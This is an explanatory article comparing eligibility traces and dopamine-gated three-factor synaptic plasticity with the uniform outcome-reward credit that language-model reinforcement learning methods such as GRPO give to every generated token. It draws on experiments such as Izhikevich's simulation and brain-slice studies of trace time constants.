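# Eligibility traces and three-factor plasticity compared with uniform outcome credit across generated tokens

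## Delayed reward and the problem of assigning credit

Credit assignment is the task of deciding which earlier events a learning system should strengthen or weaken based on a later outcome. It becomes hard when the outcome comes late, as it often does for animals and the language models behind chatbots.

A hungry rat in an unfamiliar cage sniffs at a corner, rears up, knocks a lever, turns round and begins to groom. A second or two after the lever moves, a food pellet drops into a tray. Over many repetitions, the rat learns to press the lever deliberately. Its brain has changed to favour the press much more than the grooming, although the grooming came closer in time to the food.

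A language model might generate a 10,000-token solution to a competition mathematics problem, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The solution contains false starts, a check of a small case, one useful substitution and a lot of filler. A program then compares the final answer with the correct one and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score like this, given to a whole answer after its last token, is called an outcome reward. The formal description in *OPPO* (2026), a paper on credit for single tokens, sets the reward at every earlier token to zero. Solutions of this length are ordinary. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives about 500 tokens for easy school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems.

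In both cases, the responsible activity has ended and much else has happened by the time the outcome arrives. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* illustrates this difficulty with a cook, who knows what to repeat after hearing that the seasoning was perfect but not after hearing only "great dinner!"

Psychologists and computer scientists came to the problem separately and gave it different names. *Rare Neural Correlations Implement Robotic Conditioning with Delayed Rewards and Disturbances* attributes the name "distal reward problem", which neuroscientists still use, to the psychologist Clark Hull. "Credit assignment" comes from artificial intelligence. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Marvin Minsky asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a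 success among the many decisions behind it. (Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward.) Izhikevich (2007), in *Solving the distal reward problem through linkage of STDP and dopamine signaling*, treats the two names as one problem and breaks it into several puzzles. The patterns of brain activity that led to the reward are gone by the time it arrives, many other neurons have fired during the wait, and the chemical that signals the reward spreads over a great many connections at once, most of which did not help earn it.

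The first of these puzzles is minor for language models, because the training software keeps the whole transcript and nothing has to bridge the delay. But a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, and any of 10,000 tokens may have contributed to the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general treatment of the field, notes that when a long answer earns one final reward, it remains difficult to know which tokens caused the success or failure.

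Pignatelli and colleagues define credit assignment as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They illustrate it with a toy problem in which an agent chooses between two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines whether it gets the reward. The later choices are irrelevant events because they precede the reward without affecting it. A token or synaptic event can be irrelevant in the same way.

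In principle, one could measure an event's influence directly by restoring the system to its state just before the event, substituting a different event, letting everything run on as before, and comparing the average reward. Zhang sets out the conditions under which this comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the event's effect. Restoring an earlier state is impossible in a rat and easier in a language model, though Zhang warns that feeding the same text back into the model may not restore exactly the same internal state. The method also takes a lot of computation: at ten reruns per token, testing every token in one 10,000-token solution would require 100,000 further runs. Learning systems therefore mostly rely on various less demanding ways to estimate how much each event contributed to the reward.

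### Neurons, synapses and dopamine

A neuron is a cell that signals with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A spike travels along the neuron's outgoing fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At each synapse, the sending neuron is called presynaptic and the receiving neuron postsynaptic. When a spike arrives, the presynaptic side usually releases a chemical that makes the postsynaptic neuron more likely, or at some synapses less likely, to spike. The size of that effect is the strength of the synapse. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, name changes in synaptic strength among the most prominent candidates for the physical basis of learning, because experience can alter many synapses easily and the changes can last. A lasting increase in strength is called long-term potentiation, and a lasting decrease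 is called long-term depression.

The oldest rule for such changes bears the name of the psychologist Donald Hebb. In Hebbian learning, a synapse grows stronger when its presynaptic neuron takes part in making the postsynaptic neuron fire. The simplest version is a product:

change in strength = η × (presynaptic activity) × (postsynaptic activity)

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The formula has no term for the outcome. Left to this rule alone, the rat's brain would strengthen the connections behind grooming as readily as those behind the lever press, since both sets of neurons fired together in the required way. Something has to bring the food into the equation.

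The leading candidate is dopamine, a chemical that a small population of neurons deep in the brain releases over wide areas. One might expect those neurons simply to fire whenever something good happens. In 1997 Schultz and colleagues reported otherwise, in work on macaque monkeys that *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes. The neurons fired faster when juice came unexpectedly, but not when the monkey had reason to expect it. If a visual cue regularly preceded the juice, the burst came at the cue. If the cue appeared and the juice then failed to arrive, firing dropped. What the cells appeared to track was the reward prediction error, which *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* defines as the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted:

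prediction error = reward received − reward expected

Suppose a lever press yields one pellet seven times in ten, and the rat's expectation has settled at 0.7. A pellet then gives an error of +0.3, and an empty tray gives an error of −0.7. Over many presses these errors average to zero (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0), so such a signal produces no net change once the expectation is accurate. Dopamine neurons show these positive and negative errors more clearly as a population than individually. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, 13 of 44 neurons in control rats changed their firing significantly when a reward was unexpected, and 7 of 44 did so when an expected reward was omitted, although the neurons as a group shifted in the predicted directions.

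The dopamine burst's move from juice to cue partly solves the problem of delay, because an early cue can take over some of the reward's role in reinforcement. *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex* (Stolyarova, 2018) describes two mechanisms that work together. On longer timescales, the intermediate steps towards a goal acquire value of their own and reinforce the steps before them. Over delays of a few seconds, an eligibility trace can link activity to a later reward. The trace is a fading record of recent activity, kept at the synapse, that marks the synapse as open to change. Even with both mechanisms, and with a signal improved by subtracting the expected reward, dopamine still delivers much the same signal to every synapse within reach.

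### Policies, sampling and gradients

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of parameters, which play roughly the same role as synaptic strengths in a brain. Given a prompt and the tokens generated so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so the model is a policy whose actions are tokens.

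To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This is sampling. Because of it the same prompt yields different answers on different attempts, some right and some wrong, and training on rewards depends on that variety: if every attempt came out the same, there would be nothing to prefer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is therefore a sum. For an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_L to a prompt x,

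log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

where π stands for the policy. Each token contributes one term. Any training step that makes the whole answer more likely does so by acting on these terms.

A policy gradient method changes a model's parameters so that sampled actions become more likely in proportion to how well things turned out. It uses a gradient, a list with one entry for each parameter that gives the rate at which some quantity changes when that parameter changes slightly. If raising one parameter by 0.001 lifts the probability of a token from 0.2000 to 0.2003, the entry for that parameter is 0.3. Feng's *Training LLMs using RL* explains the use of gradients with a story about a schoolgirl who solves mathematics problems. A machine marks only her final answer, not her working. Someone then works out, for every neuron in her head, which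 tiny nudge would have made her more likely to produce exactly what she produced. If the answer was right, all the neurons get that nudge, and if it was wrong, they get the opposite one. This sounds crude, but it is close to how developers train models to reason.

With billions of parameters, trying each nudge separately is out of the question. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network. In the notation of Wang and Halassa (2022), in *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems*, the gradient for the connections into layer i is

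e_i × f(a_{i−1})ᵀ, with e_i = (W_{i+1}ᵀ e_{i+1}) ∘ f′(a_i)

Here f(a_{i−1}) is the activity arriving from the layer below, and e_i is an error signal for each unit in layer i. To compute e_i, the algorithm sends the errors of the layer above back through the connections W_{i+1} that carried the activity forward. It then multiplies the result, unit by unit (∘), by f′(a_i), the sensitivity of each unit's output to its input. The first line closely resembles Hebb's rule, with an error in place of postsynaptic activity. In training on rewards, the algorithm applies the same backward pass to the log-probability of a token instead of an error. The resulting gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the chance of that token, but not whether the token helped the solution.

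### When it happened, and which connections produced it

Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* divides the credit assignment problem into two parts. Temporal credit, which appears in the title of Sutton's (1984) doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, concerns when the responsible event happened, whether at the lever or during the grooming, at the useful substitution or in the filler around it. Structural credit concerns which connections produced that event. Even if the rat's brain could identify the exact moment of the lever press, many synapses were active then, and only some of them helped to move the paw.

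Pignatelli and colleagues use "structural credit" to mean the share of credit that belongs to each parameter in a network, which is the sense used here. Stolyarova uses the phrase for an animal's problem of finding out which of several cues matters. A reader who moves between the two literatures can easily mistake these for the same question.

Once a token in a language model has its credit, backpropagation largely solves the structural problem by computing how each parameter affected that token. No one has yet established an equivalent mechanism in the brain. A synapse can change only through signals present at the synapse itself, as Bredenberg and Savin stress, but the animal's success depends on neurons all over the brain. *Spatio-Temporal Credit Assignment in Neuronal Population Learning* adds that a single release of transmitter lasts milliseconds, far less than any decision, and has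 only a tenuous, nonlinear relation to the animal's behavior. Wang and Halassa argue that learning would be highly inefficient if every synapse simply used the full prediction error, because different cues and actions contribute to that error in different degrees.

The usual objection to the idea that brains run something like backpropagation is that the algorithm needs backward connections that precisely mirror the forward ones, and brains do not generally have them. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) weakened this objection by showing that a network can learn even when errors return through fixed random connections. It did not show that cortex learns this way. Several current theories give different neurons different teaching signals instead of broadcasting one number to all of them, but according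 to *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, the brain's solution remains unknown.

Synapses have a plausible mechanism for marking recent activity, but it is unsettled how the brain finds the right connections to change. Language-model training finds the right connections in a model precisely, but often assigns credit without regard to time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that most current methods, including the widely used algorithm GRPO, send the same signal to every token of an answer.

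In the toy problem where only the first choice counts, a learner that favours recent events gives the most credit to the last choice, which did nothing. A learner that shares credit equally gives the first choice no more than each of the irrelevant ones. Although neither rule singles out the first choice on a single trial, rats learn to press levers and language models learn to solve competition problems. Repetition must be part of the explanation, since an irrelevant event that accompanies success once may accompany failure the next time. How much repetition helps each rule depends on how the rule distributes credit and on what tends to happen just before a reward. The question is whether each rule strengthens the causes of the reward, irrelevant events that happened to precede it, or noise.

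## Eligibility traces and the three-factor learning rule

With an eligibility trace, learning at a synapse takes two steps. Joint activity of the two neurons sets the trace but does not yet change the synapse's strength. If a third factor, such as a burst of dopamine, arrives in time, it converts what is left of the trace into a lasting change. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, call a change in the trace a "candidate weight change", where "weight" means synaptic strength. Standard electrical recordings do not show the trace directly.

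### The two equations

For a synapse from neuron j to neuron i, Gerstner and colleagues write one equation for the trace and one for the weight:

de_ij/dt = η f(x_j) g(y_i) − e_ij/τ

dw_ij/dt = e_ij × M(t)

In the trace equation, e_ij is the size of the trace. The presynaptic factor x_j might be the amount of transmitter reaching the synapse, and the postsynaptic factor y_i might be the voltage of the receiving neuron near that synapse. The functions f and g turn these quantities into contributions, and η is the learning speed, as in Hebb's rule. Because the rule multiplies the contributions, a presynaptic spike that reaches a resting neuron adds nothing, and neither does a change in the receiving neuron without a presynaptic spike. The last term makes the trace fade, so a fraction exp(−t/τ) remains t seconds after the activity stops, where τ is the time constant. With τ = 1 s, 37% is left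 after 1 s, 5% after 3 s and 0.7% after 5 s.

In the weight equation, w_ij is the strength of the synapse and M is the third factor. If M is zero, the trace fades and the weight doesn't change, however strongly the two neurons fired together. If M is positive, a positive trace strengthens the synapse, and a larger M strengthens it faster. If M is negative, the same trace weakens the synapse. In some versions the trace can be negative, which reverses the effects of M.

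The rat from the previous section expects 0.7 of a pellet per lever press. Suppose the press leaves a trace of size 1, and a brief pulse of dopamine proportional to the prediction error arrives one second later, when 37% of the trace remains. A pellet changes the weight by 0.37 × 0.3 = +0.11, and an empty tray changes it by 0.37 × (−0.7) = −0.26. If the rat was grooming 0.2 s before the pellet dropped, 82% of the grooming trace remains, and on that trial the synapses behind the irrelevant grooming gain 0.25, more than twice as much as those behind the press that caused the pellet.

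A dopamine concentration cannot fall below zero, so it cannot directly represent negative values of M. Gerstner and colleagues suggest that M could be the concentration's deviation from a running average. Alternatively, one chemical could represent positive values and another negative ones.

### What counts as a third factor

In most models of plain Hebbian learning, the trace becomes a weight change immediately, with no further condition. The review *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* gives the example of a rat in a T-shaped maze. At the junction, hippocampal cells that represent the rat's position fire together with cells in the striatum that represent "turn left". If the rat then finds food in the left arm, a success signal can go to every synapse in the striatum without strengthening them all, because the connections from the position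 cells to the silent "turn right" cells have no trace.

Gerstner and colleagues call a plasticity rule three-factor only if its third factor carries feedback about how well the network as a whole is performing. The Clopath rule combines a presynaptic term with two measures of the postsynaptic voltage, but they class it as a two-factor rule because all its terms describe the two neurons at the synapse. Reward minus expected reward qualifies as a third factor, which is why some policy-gradient methods can also take this form. Surprise may qualify too. For example, a baby who happens to catch a toy hanging over the cradle gets no food for it, but does get a great deal of new experience.

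M has no index in the weight equation because every synapse receives the same value, which is roughly true of dopamine. Gerstner and colleagues also describe rules with less uniform signals. Replacing M with h_i(M) lets each neuron respond to the common signal in its own way, or not at all. The fixed random feedback connections of Lillicrap and colleagues can fit this form. Replacing M with M_i gives each neuron its own error signal. Backpropagation has this form, with each unit's error as M_i.

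With a single M, synapses differ only in their traces, so the trace has to encode both when the responsible event happened and which connections produced it. An M_i carries part of that information, since it can make one neuron more active and its neighbour less. This makes learning much more precise, but it again raises the question of how a brain would deliver the right error to each cell. The broadcast rule doesn't require cell-specific errors, but it needs repetition to learn.

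### From Klopf's pleasure-seeking neuron to "three factors"

Gerstner and colleagues trace rules of this type back at least to work by Crow in the 1960s. Klopf wrote of eligibility in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972), a report from a US Air Force laboratory. Klopf proposed that a neuron behaves like a hedonist, with depolarization (a voltage change that brings it closer to firing) as its pleasure and hyperpolarization (a change in the opposite direction) as its pain.

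Klopf proposed that when a neuron fires, the synapses that were active in the lead-up become eligible to change. If further depolarization follows, the eligible excitatory synapses grow stronger, and the neuron becomes more likely to fire in response to the same input. If hyperpolarization follows, the eligible inhibitory synapses grow stronger instead. Klopf took the timing from experiments on Pavlovian conditioning, in which the second stimulus works best about 400 ms after the first and has no effect beyond a few seconds. Unlike Hebb, he made the change depend on what the neuron received after it fired.

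Klopf also saw that repeated input could reinforce itself, regardless of its consequences. To prevent this, his theory did not allow a synapse to change in response to a reinforcing signal that the same synapse had delivered. In modern terms, each neuron's later input was the outcome signal for its own earlier firing, so the neurons did not share a common M.

Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton took up these ideas at the University of Massachusetts. In *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (1981), they thank Klopf for "a set of ideas so rich in possibilities" and work through several candidate rules, including one that uses an exponentially fading trace and another that keeps separate averages for the two terms that make up eligibility.

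Gerstner and colleagues find some early studies, including Klopf's work and an early paper by Sutton and Barto, unclear on whether presynaptic activity alone is enough to set the trace. Klopf's 1972 report, however, makes the neuron's firing a condition of eligibility. The choice matters in the T-maze, where the position cells send spikes to both the "turn left" and "turn right" cells. If presynaptic activity alone set the trace, food in the left arm would strengthen both sets of connections, and the rat would learn that the junction is a good place without learning which way to turn. Later papers by Barto required both presynaptic and postsynaptic activity, and as far as Gerstner and colleagues know, Barto was also the first to write of "three factors".

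### Izhikevich's simulation

The equations show that a trace can survive a delay, but not that a whole network, with thousands of synapses active during the wait, will strengthen the right one. Eugene Izhikevich tested whether it would in a computer simulation published in 2007. A patent application with the same title as the paper, *Solving the distal reward problem through linkage of STDP and dopamine signaling*, gives the details.

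STDP stands for spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a form of Hebbian learning in which the order of the spikes matters. If the presynaptic neuron fires just before the postsynaptic one, the synapse strengthens. If the order is reversed, it weakens. The effect is large only when the spikes are within some tens of milliseconds of each other. In ordinary STDP the weight changes immediately, but in Izhikevich's model each pair of spikes changes the trace instead. With D for the concentration of dopamine, and in the form used by *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System*, a paper that restates the model for a computer built to imitate neurons, the equations are:

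de/dt = −e/τ_e + (a jump of STDP(Δt) at each pairing)

dD/dt = −D/τ_D + (a jump at each release of dopamine)

dw/dt = e × D

Δt is the time from the presynaptic spike to the postsynaptic spike. Izhikevich set τ_e to 1 s and τ_D to 0.2 s, so dopamine decays much faster than the trace.

The network had 1,000 neurons, 800 of them excitatory, and 100,000 synapses. Each neuron fired about once a second, largely at random. Izhikevich picked one synapse between two excitatory neurons and set its strength to zero. Every few minutes the postsynaptic neuron happened to fire within 10 ms after the presynaptic one, and the program then released a pulse of dopamine to the entire network after a random delay of 1 to 3 s. By then, 37% to 5% of the trace from the rewarded pairing remained, or about 16% on average if all delays in that range are equally likely.

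Both neurons usually fired again during the wait, but these spikes had little effect on the eligibility trace. Spikes more than 50 ms apart barely alter the trace, and two neurons that each fire once a second will produce another pairing within 50 ms only about once every 20 s. A 2 s wait therefore has roughly a 10% chance of containing one.

With so many other synapses, some pairs of neurons always fire together by chance just before the dopamine arrives. Their traces are more recent, so they can be larger than the trace at the synapse that triggered the reward, and on any one trial the wrong synapses may change the most. But in these chance pairings the presynaptic neuron fires first about as often as it fires second, so the increases and decreases cancel over many rewards. Izhikevich also made the weakening side of the STDP curve larger than the strengthening side, so the other synapses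 weaken slightly on average. The increases at the chosen synapse don't cancel, because the reward was triggered only when its presynaptic neuron fired first.

In 42 of 50 runs, each with a different synapse and different delays, the chosen synapse reached the maximum strength within an hour of simulated time, after only 40 ± 8 rewards. A stronger synapse makes the rewarded pairing more common, which brings more rewards and strengthens the synapse further. On average, the frequency of rewards tripled. In the run that Izhikevich describes in detail, other synapses also changed, but none reached the maximum.

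The bias towards weakening also offsets the effect of resting dopamine, which would otherwise slowly strengthen even unrewarded synapses. The resting level in the model is only 2 nM, compared with a rise of 500 nM at each reward, but it acts for as long as the trace lasts. Integrating e × D shows that it adds a little under a fifth as much to the weight as a pulse arriving two seconds after the pairing.

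### What the cancellation protects against

Izhikevich also gave the network tasks more like those an animal faces. In one, he presented 100 stimuli in random order, about five a second. Each stimulus made its own group of 50 neurons fire at once. Dopamine followed only one of the stimuli, after a delay of up to a second, and a few irrelevant stimuli often fell within that delay. After about 100 rewards, the network responded much more strongly to the rewarded stimulus than to the others, because each of the others came before the dopamine only occasionally.

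In another task, the network had to respond to a stimulus with more spikes in neuron group A than in group B. The proportion of A responses rose to nearly 80% in fewer than 100 trials. After 400 trials, Izhikevich began rewarding B instead, and the network switched in fewer than 50 trials. It learned the correct response in all 20 repetitions of the experiment.

The connections from the stimulus to B also grew stronger while A was earning the rewards, though less so. Some B neurons fired in response to the stimulus on trials that A won, and their synapses strengthened because the spikes came in the right order and before the dopamine. Izhikevich suggests that competition between the groups would sharpen the difference. The cancellation removes only pairings whose order is random, so it can miss an irrelevant but well-organised event, like grooming, that produces spikes in the same order every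 time. Dopamine in this task only ever rose above its resting level, so a B response on an unrewarded trial was not penalised. A third factor that goes negative when an expected reward fails to arrive could penalise it, and Izhikevich notes that the model allows negative values as a form of punishment.

The mechanism also depends on precise spike timing. If neurons represent an event by firing rapidly for a while rather than at exact moments, they produce many close spike pairs in both orders. The weakening side of the curve then dominates, and Izhikevich expects the rule to fail.

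Izhikevich's result would also probably suffer if dopamine turned the weakening side of the curve into strengthening. Kotajima, Furuichi and Kohno (2026), in *Dopamine modulation of spike-timing-dependent plasticity for spatio-temporal spike pattern detection*, started from an experiment in which spike pairs strengthened the synapse in either order when dopamine was present. They simulated one neuron with 2,000 inputs that had to detect a 50 ms pattern in random noise. Dopamine acted on the pairing rule, not on a stored trace. A small amount released 10 ms after the pattern began raised the success rate from 18% to 44% without false alarms. Larger amounts, or most doses released with no delay, strengthened irrelevant inputs and made the neuron fire at the wrong times. This evidence is only suggestive for Izhikevich's result, because the model is different and its delays are much shorter.

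### How long a trace should last

Izhikevich assumed a time constant of 1 s, though theorists had an argument for a value of about that size. Gerstner and colleagues illustrate it with a baby who reaches for a bottle of milk three times, taking about a second each time, and succeeds only on the third attempt. If the trace lasts much less than a second, it fades before the milk arrives and the baby learns nothing, but if it lasts much longer, the two failed attempts get almost as much credit as the successful one.

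Suppose the attempts come 3, 2 and 1 s before the milk and leave equal traces. The table shows how much of each trace remains when the milk arrives.

| Time constant τ | First attempt (failed) | Second attempt (failed) | Third attempt (successful) | Third attempt's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | almost 0 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 99% |
| 1 s | 5% | 14% | 37% | 67% |
| 2 s | 22% | 37% | 61% | 51% |
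| 10 s | 74% | 82% | 90% | 37% |

An equal split would give the successful attempt 33% of the credit, so a trace of 10 s hardly distinguishes success from failure. The shortest trace gives the successful attempt the largest share, but so little of it is left by the time the milk arrives that almost anything more recent would outweigh it. For example, an irrelevant pairing 0.2 s before the milk would have a trace about 55 times as large.

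The trace should last about as long as the typical delay between action and reward. If irrelevant pairings occur at a steady rate and all push in the same direction, their combined trace is proportional to τ. The trace of a cause that happened D seconds ago is proportional to exp(−D/τ). The ratio of the cause's trace to the irrelevant trace, exp(−D/τ)/τ, is largest when τ = D. If the irrelevant pairings are as often negative as positive, they cancel on average but leave random fluctuations that grow with the square root of τ, and the best value becomes τ = 2D. For a reward that comes one second after the action, the best τ is therefore 1 to 2 s.

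Gerstner and colleagues consider eligibility traces of about 0.2 to 2 s useful for learning simple actions, and traces under 0.1 s or over 10 s less useful. They cite an experiment in which people learned less well when the reward came 10 s late. Surprising events may leave little or no delay for a trace to bridge, but they still expect a time constant of around 1 s, with the strongest effect when signal and event nearly coincide. Their argument depends on the delay being fairly predictable, and one time constant cannot suit every task. The tags that help make memories permanent last about an hour.

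In 2007, as Izhikevich acknowledged, there was no direct evidence for or against the idea that dopamine acts on STDP in this way. The range of 0.2 to 2 s remained a prediction for years, because few studies had measured the time constant before 2015, apart from one in locusts.

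## How long synapses stay eligible: the laboratory evidence

To detect an eligibility trace, an experimenter has to control the presynaptic input, the postsynaptic spikes and the third factor separately, and deliver the third factor after a delay. If a synapse strengthens when the third factor follows paired input and spikes, but not after the pairing alone or the third factor alone, something at the synapse must have outlasted the pairing. Most such experiments use brain slices about 0.3 mm thick, kept alive in oxygenated fluid, where a fine glass electrode can record from a single neuron and make it fire.

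Researchers measure these delays from different starting points. The delays given here run from the end of the pairing to the start of the third factor, the convention Gerstner and colleagues use. A negative delay means the third factor started before the pairing ended.

### Dopamine in the striatum

The striatum, a region deep in the brain, helps select actions and receives dopamine signals related to reward. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, Yagishita and colleagues (2014) studied a part of the mouse striatum called the nucleus accumbens. They measured spines, the tiny bulges on a neuron's input branches (its dendrites) where most excitatory synapses sit. A larger spine usually means a stronger synapse.

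A flash of light released the transmitter glutamate at one spine, and three postsynaptic spikes followed immediately. The experimenters repeated this pairing ten times in one second. They also used light to activate dopamine fibres for 0.3 s, at various times relative to the pairings, and ran the whole sequence 15 times. The spines did not grow without dopamine. They grew most when the dopamine started 0.4 s before the pairings ended, and still grew when it started 1 s after the end. Dopamine that started 2 s before the end or 4 s after it had no effect.

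Yagishita and colleagues give the window as 0.3 to 2 s because they count from the first pair of the train. Counted from the end of the train, it runs from −0.7 to +1 s. At the best delay, the dopamine overlapped with the pairing, so hardly any eligibility trace is needed to explain its effect, but the growth at +1 s does require one.

Shindou, Shindou and colleagues (2018), in *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*, do not accept that this experiment revealed a trace. They interpret it as showing that the spines grew only if dopamine arrived while glutamate was still active. That is hard to reconcile with an upper limit of 2 s, which is one second after the last pair. Gerstner and colleagues also read the data as showing growth at that point.

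Shindou and colleagues tested a different part of the mouse striatum with a much shorter pairing. Each pairing consisted of one presynaptic input followed by three postsynaptic spikes and lasted about 30 ms, so counting from its start or its end makes little difference. They repeated it 60 times, once every 10 s. The neurons carried D1 receptors, one of the two main types of dopamine receptor in the striatum.

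Without dopamine, this pairing weakened the synapses by 32%. Nimodipine, a drug that blocks one kind of calcium channel, prevented the weakening. With nimodipine present, a pulse of dopamine 2 s after each pairing strengthened the synapses by 27%, while pulses at −2, 0 and +4 s produced no significant change. Without nimodipine, only the pulse at 2 s cancelled the weakening. Blocking the weakening left the trace intact, so weakening and eligibility must be separate processes. Because the pairings were 10 s apart, dopamine 2 s before one pairing also came 8 s after the previous one, so dopamine produced no significant strengthening at that longer delay either.

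The groups under nimodipine were small, with four to seven neurons at each delay. The average change at 0 s was +6%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, so the gap between 0 s and 2 s is only about 1.2 times its standard error. The paper also reports P = 0.009 for the strengthening at 2 s, but the t value beside it (2.16 with 12 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a P of about 0.05. The result without nimodipine is firmer, at P = 0.004. The evidence that dopamine strengthens synapses at 2 s is reasonable, but the evidence that it fails to do so at 0 s is much weaker.

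### Separate traces for strengthening and weakening in the cortex

In *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, He, Huertas and colleagues (2015) worked with slices of mouse visual and prefrontal cortex. (LTP and LTD are long-term potentiation and long-term depression.) They stimulated two separate sets of fibres leading to the same neuron, one 10 ms before a burst of four postsynaptic spikes and the other 10 ms after it. After 200 such pairings in 20 s, they released a chemical onto the neuron from a pipette for 10 s.

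Neither the pairings nor the chemicals changed the synapses on their own. Noradrenaline given after the pairings strengthened only the synapses whose input had come before the spikes. Serotonin weakened only those whose input had come after the spikes. Both sets of synapses were on the same neuron and received the same chemical, so the difference must come from what each pairing had left behind. Dopamine had no effect in visual cortex, but it could replace noradrenaline in prefrontal cortex.

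Delaying the noradrenaline by 5 s roughly halved the strengthening, and a 10 s delay eliminated it. The trace for weakening was shorter. According to Gerstner and colleagues, serotonin still worked at 2.5 s but failed at 5 s. The noradrenaline figures don't quite fit the exponential trace of the standard equations, which would leave a quarter of the strengthening at 10 s if half remained at 5 s. The length of the puff can't explain the mismatch, because under those equations a longer puff multiplies the effect by the same factor at every delay. Perhaps a trace must exceed some threshold to have any effect, or the measurements were too noisy to detect the remaining quarter.

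Two hundred pairings in 20 s are unlike ordinary experience, so He and colleagues also tried 40 single pairings, 20 s apart. After each one, one second of flashing light made nerve fibres in the slice release their own noradrenaline or serotonin. This strengthened or weakened the synapses as before. Control synapses that received their pairings 10 s away from the flashes did not change. In a further test, releasing the chemicals before the pairings had no effect, so the order matters, as it should for a reward that follows an action.

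Two traces with different lifetimes can also stop learning at the right point. He and colleagues simulated a network that received a brief stimulus and, one second later, a reward. Each weight changed in proportion to the strengthening trace minus the weakening trace at the moment of reward. Early in training, the network's response to the stimulus died out long before the reward. By the time the reward came, the short weakening trace had mostly faded and the longer strengthening trace dominated, so the connections grew and the response lasted longer. Once the response lasted nearly until the reward, the two traces were equal and the weights stopped changing. Learning can therefore stop even if the reward signal stays the same size, whereas the rule in the previous section stops only when the prediction error is zero. However, the simulation assumes that the weakening trace saturates at a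 higher level than the strengthening trace, which the slice experiments did not establish.

### Slower dopamine effects and plateau potentials in the hippocampus

The longest delays were measured in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine* (Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen, 2015) reports experiments on brain slices from mice 12 to 18 days old. The experimenters made the postsynaptic neuron fire 20 ms before each input, the order that normally weakens a synapse, and repeated this 100 times over about eight minutes. On its own, this procedure reduced the synaptic response to 74% of its original size. When they added dopamine to the fluid within a minute of the last pairing and left it there for 10 to 12 minutes, the response rose to 169%. Dopamine added after 10 minutes only returned the response to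 about its starting level, and dopamine added after 30 minutes had no effect.

The reversal occurred only if the experimenters kept stimulating the synapse while dopamine was present. If they paused stimulation until they had washed the dopamine out, the synapse weakened as usual. Brzosko and colleagues take this as a sign that dopamine acts selectively on active inputs. Shindou and colleagues argue that an eligibility trace should need no further activity, so this cannot be one. The pairing clearly left some change behind, because dopamine and continued stimulation had no significant effect without it. But the synapse was already weakening when the dopamine arrived, and the dopamine may have acted only on that weakening. The result shows that dopamine can act on a change that began minutes earlier, but it is weaker evidence for a silent mark than the cortical experiments.

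It does matter for Izhikevich's simulation, because dopamine that turns weakening into strengthening would upset the cancellation of chance pairings.

In a 2017 experiment included in Gerstner and colleagues' review, Bittner and colleagues found a different form of plasticity that depends on plateau potentials, large voltage rises in the dendrites that last far longer than a spike. Mice ran laps on a treadmill while the experimenters recorded from hippocampal neurons that were silent at first. After a plateau potential, either spontaneous or triggered through the electrode, a neuron began to fire at a particular place on the track, sometimes after a single lap. The change reached back to places the mouse had passed almost four seconds before the plateau. It covered more of the track when the mouse had run faster, as it would if the plasticity rule reached back a fixed time.

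In slices, Bittner and colleagues gave a neuron ten inputs too weak to make it fire and injected current to trigger a plateau potential of about 0.3 s. When the inputs and the plateau coincided, five repetitions roughly tripled the synapses' strength. The effect shrank as the gap between them grew, with a time constant of 1.3 s when the inputs came first and 0.7 s when the plateau came first.

Whether this is a three-factor rule depends on what counts as a factor. Gerstner and colleagues suggest treating the arriving input as the presynaptic factor, the slight voltage change it causes as the postsynaptic factor, and the plateau as the third. But by their own definition, a third factor carries feedback about the whole network's performance, which a plateau in one neuron need not do. The plateau is also specific to that neuron, so it resembles the M_i of the previous section more than a broadcast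 signal. Inputs that arrive up to about two seconds after the plateau also gain strength, so the rule credits events that cannot have caused the plateau. The rule therefore seems better suited to recording what happened around an important moment than to finding its cause.

### CaMKII, cyclic AMP and the enzyme that may combine them

Pairing lets calcium into the spine, where it activates the enzyme CaMKII. Dopamine acting on D1 receptors raises cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule that activates another enzyme, protein kinase A (PKA). According to Gerstner and colleagues, Yagishita's group found that CaMKII activity stayed within the stimulated spine and lasted about as long as the window for dopamine, while PKA activity spread through the cell. This suggests that CaMKII serves as the local mark and PKA as the dopamine signal.

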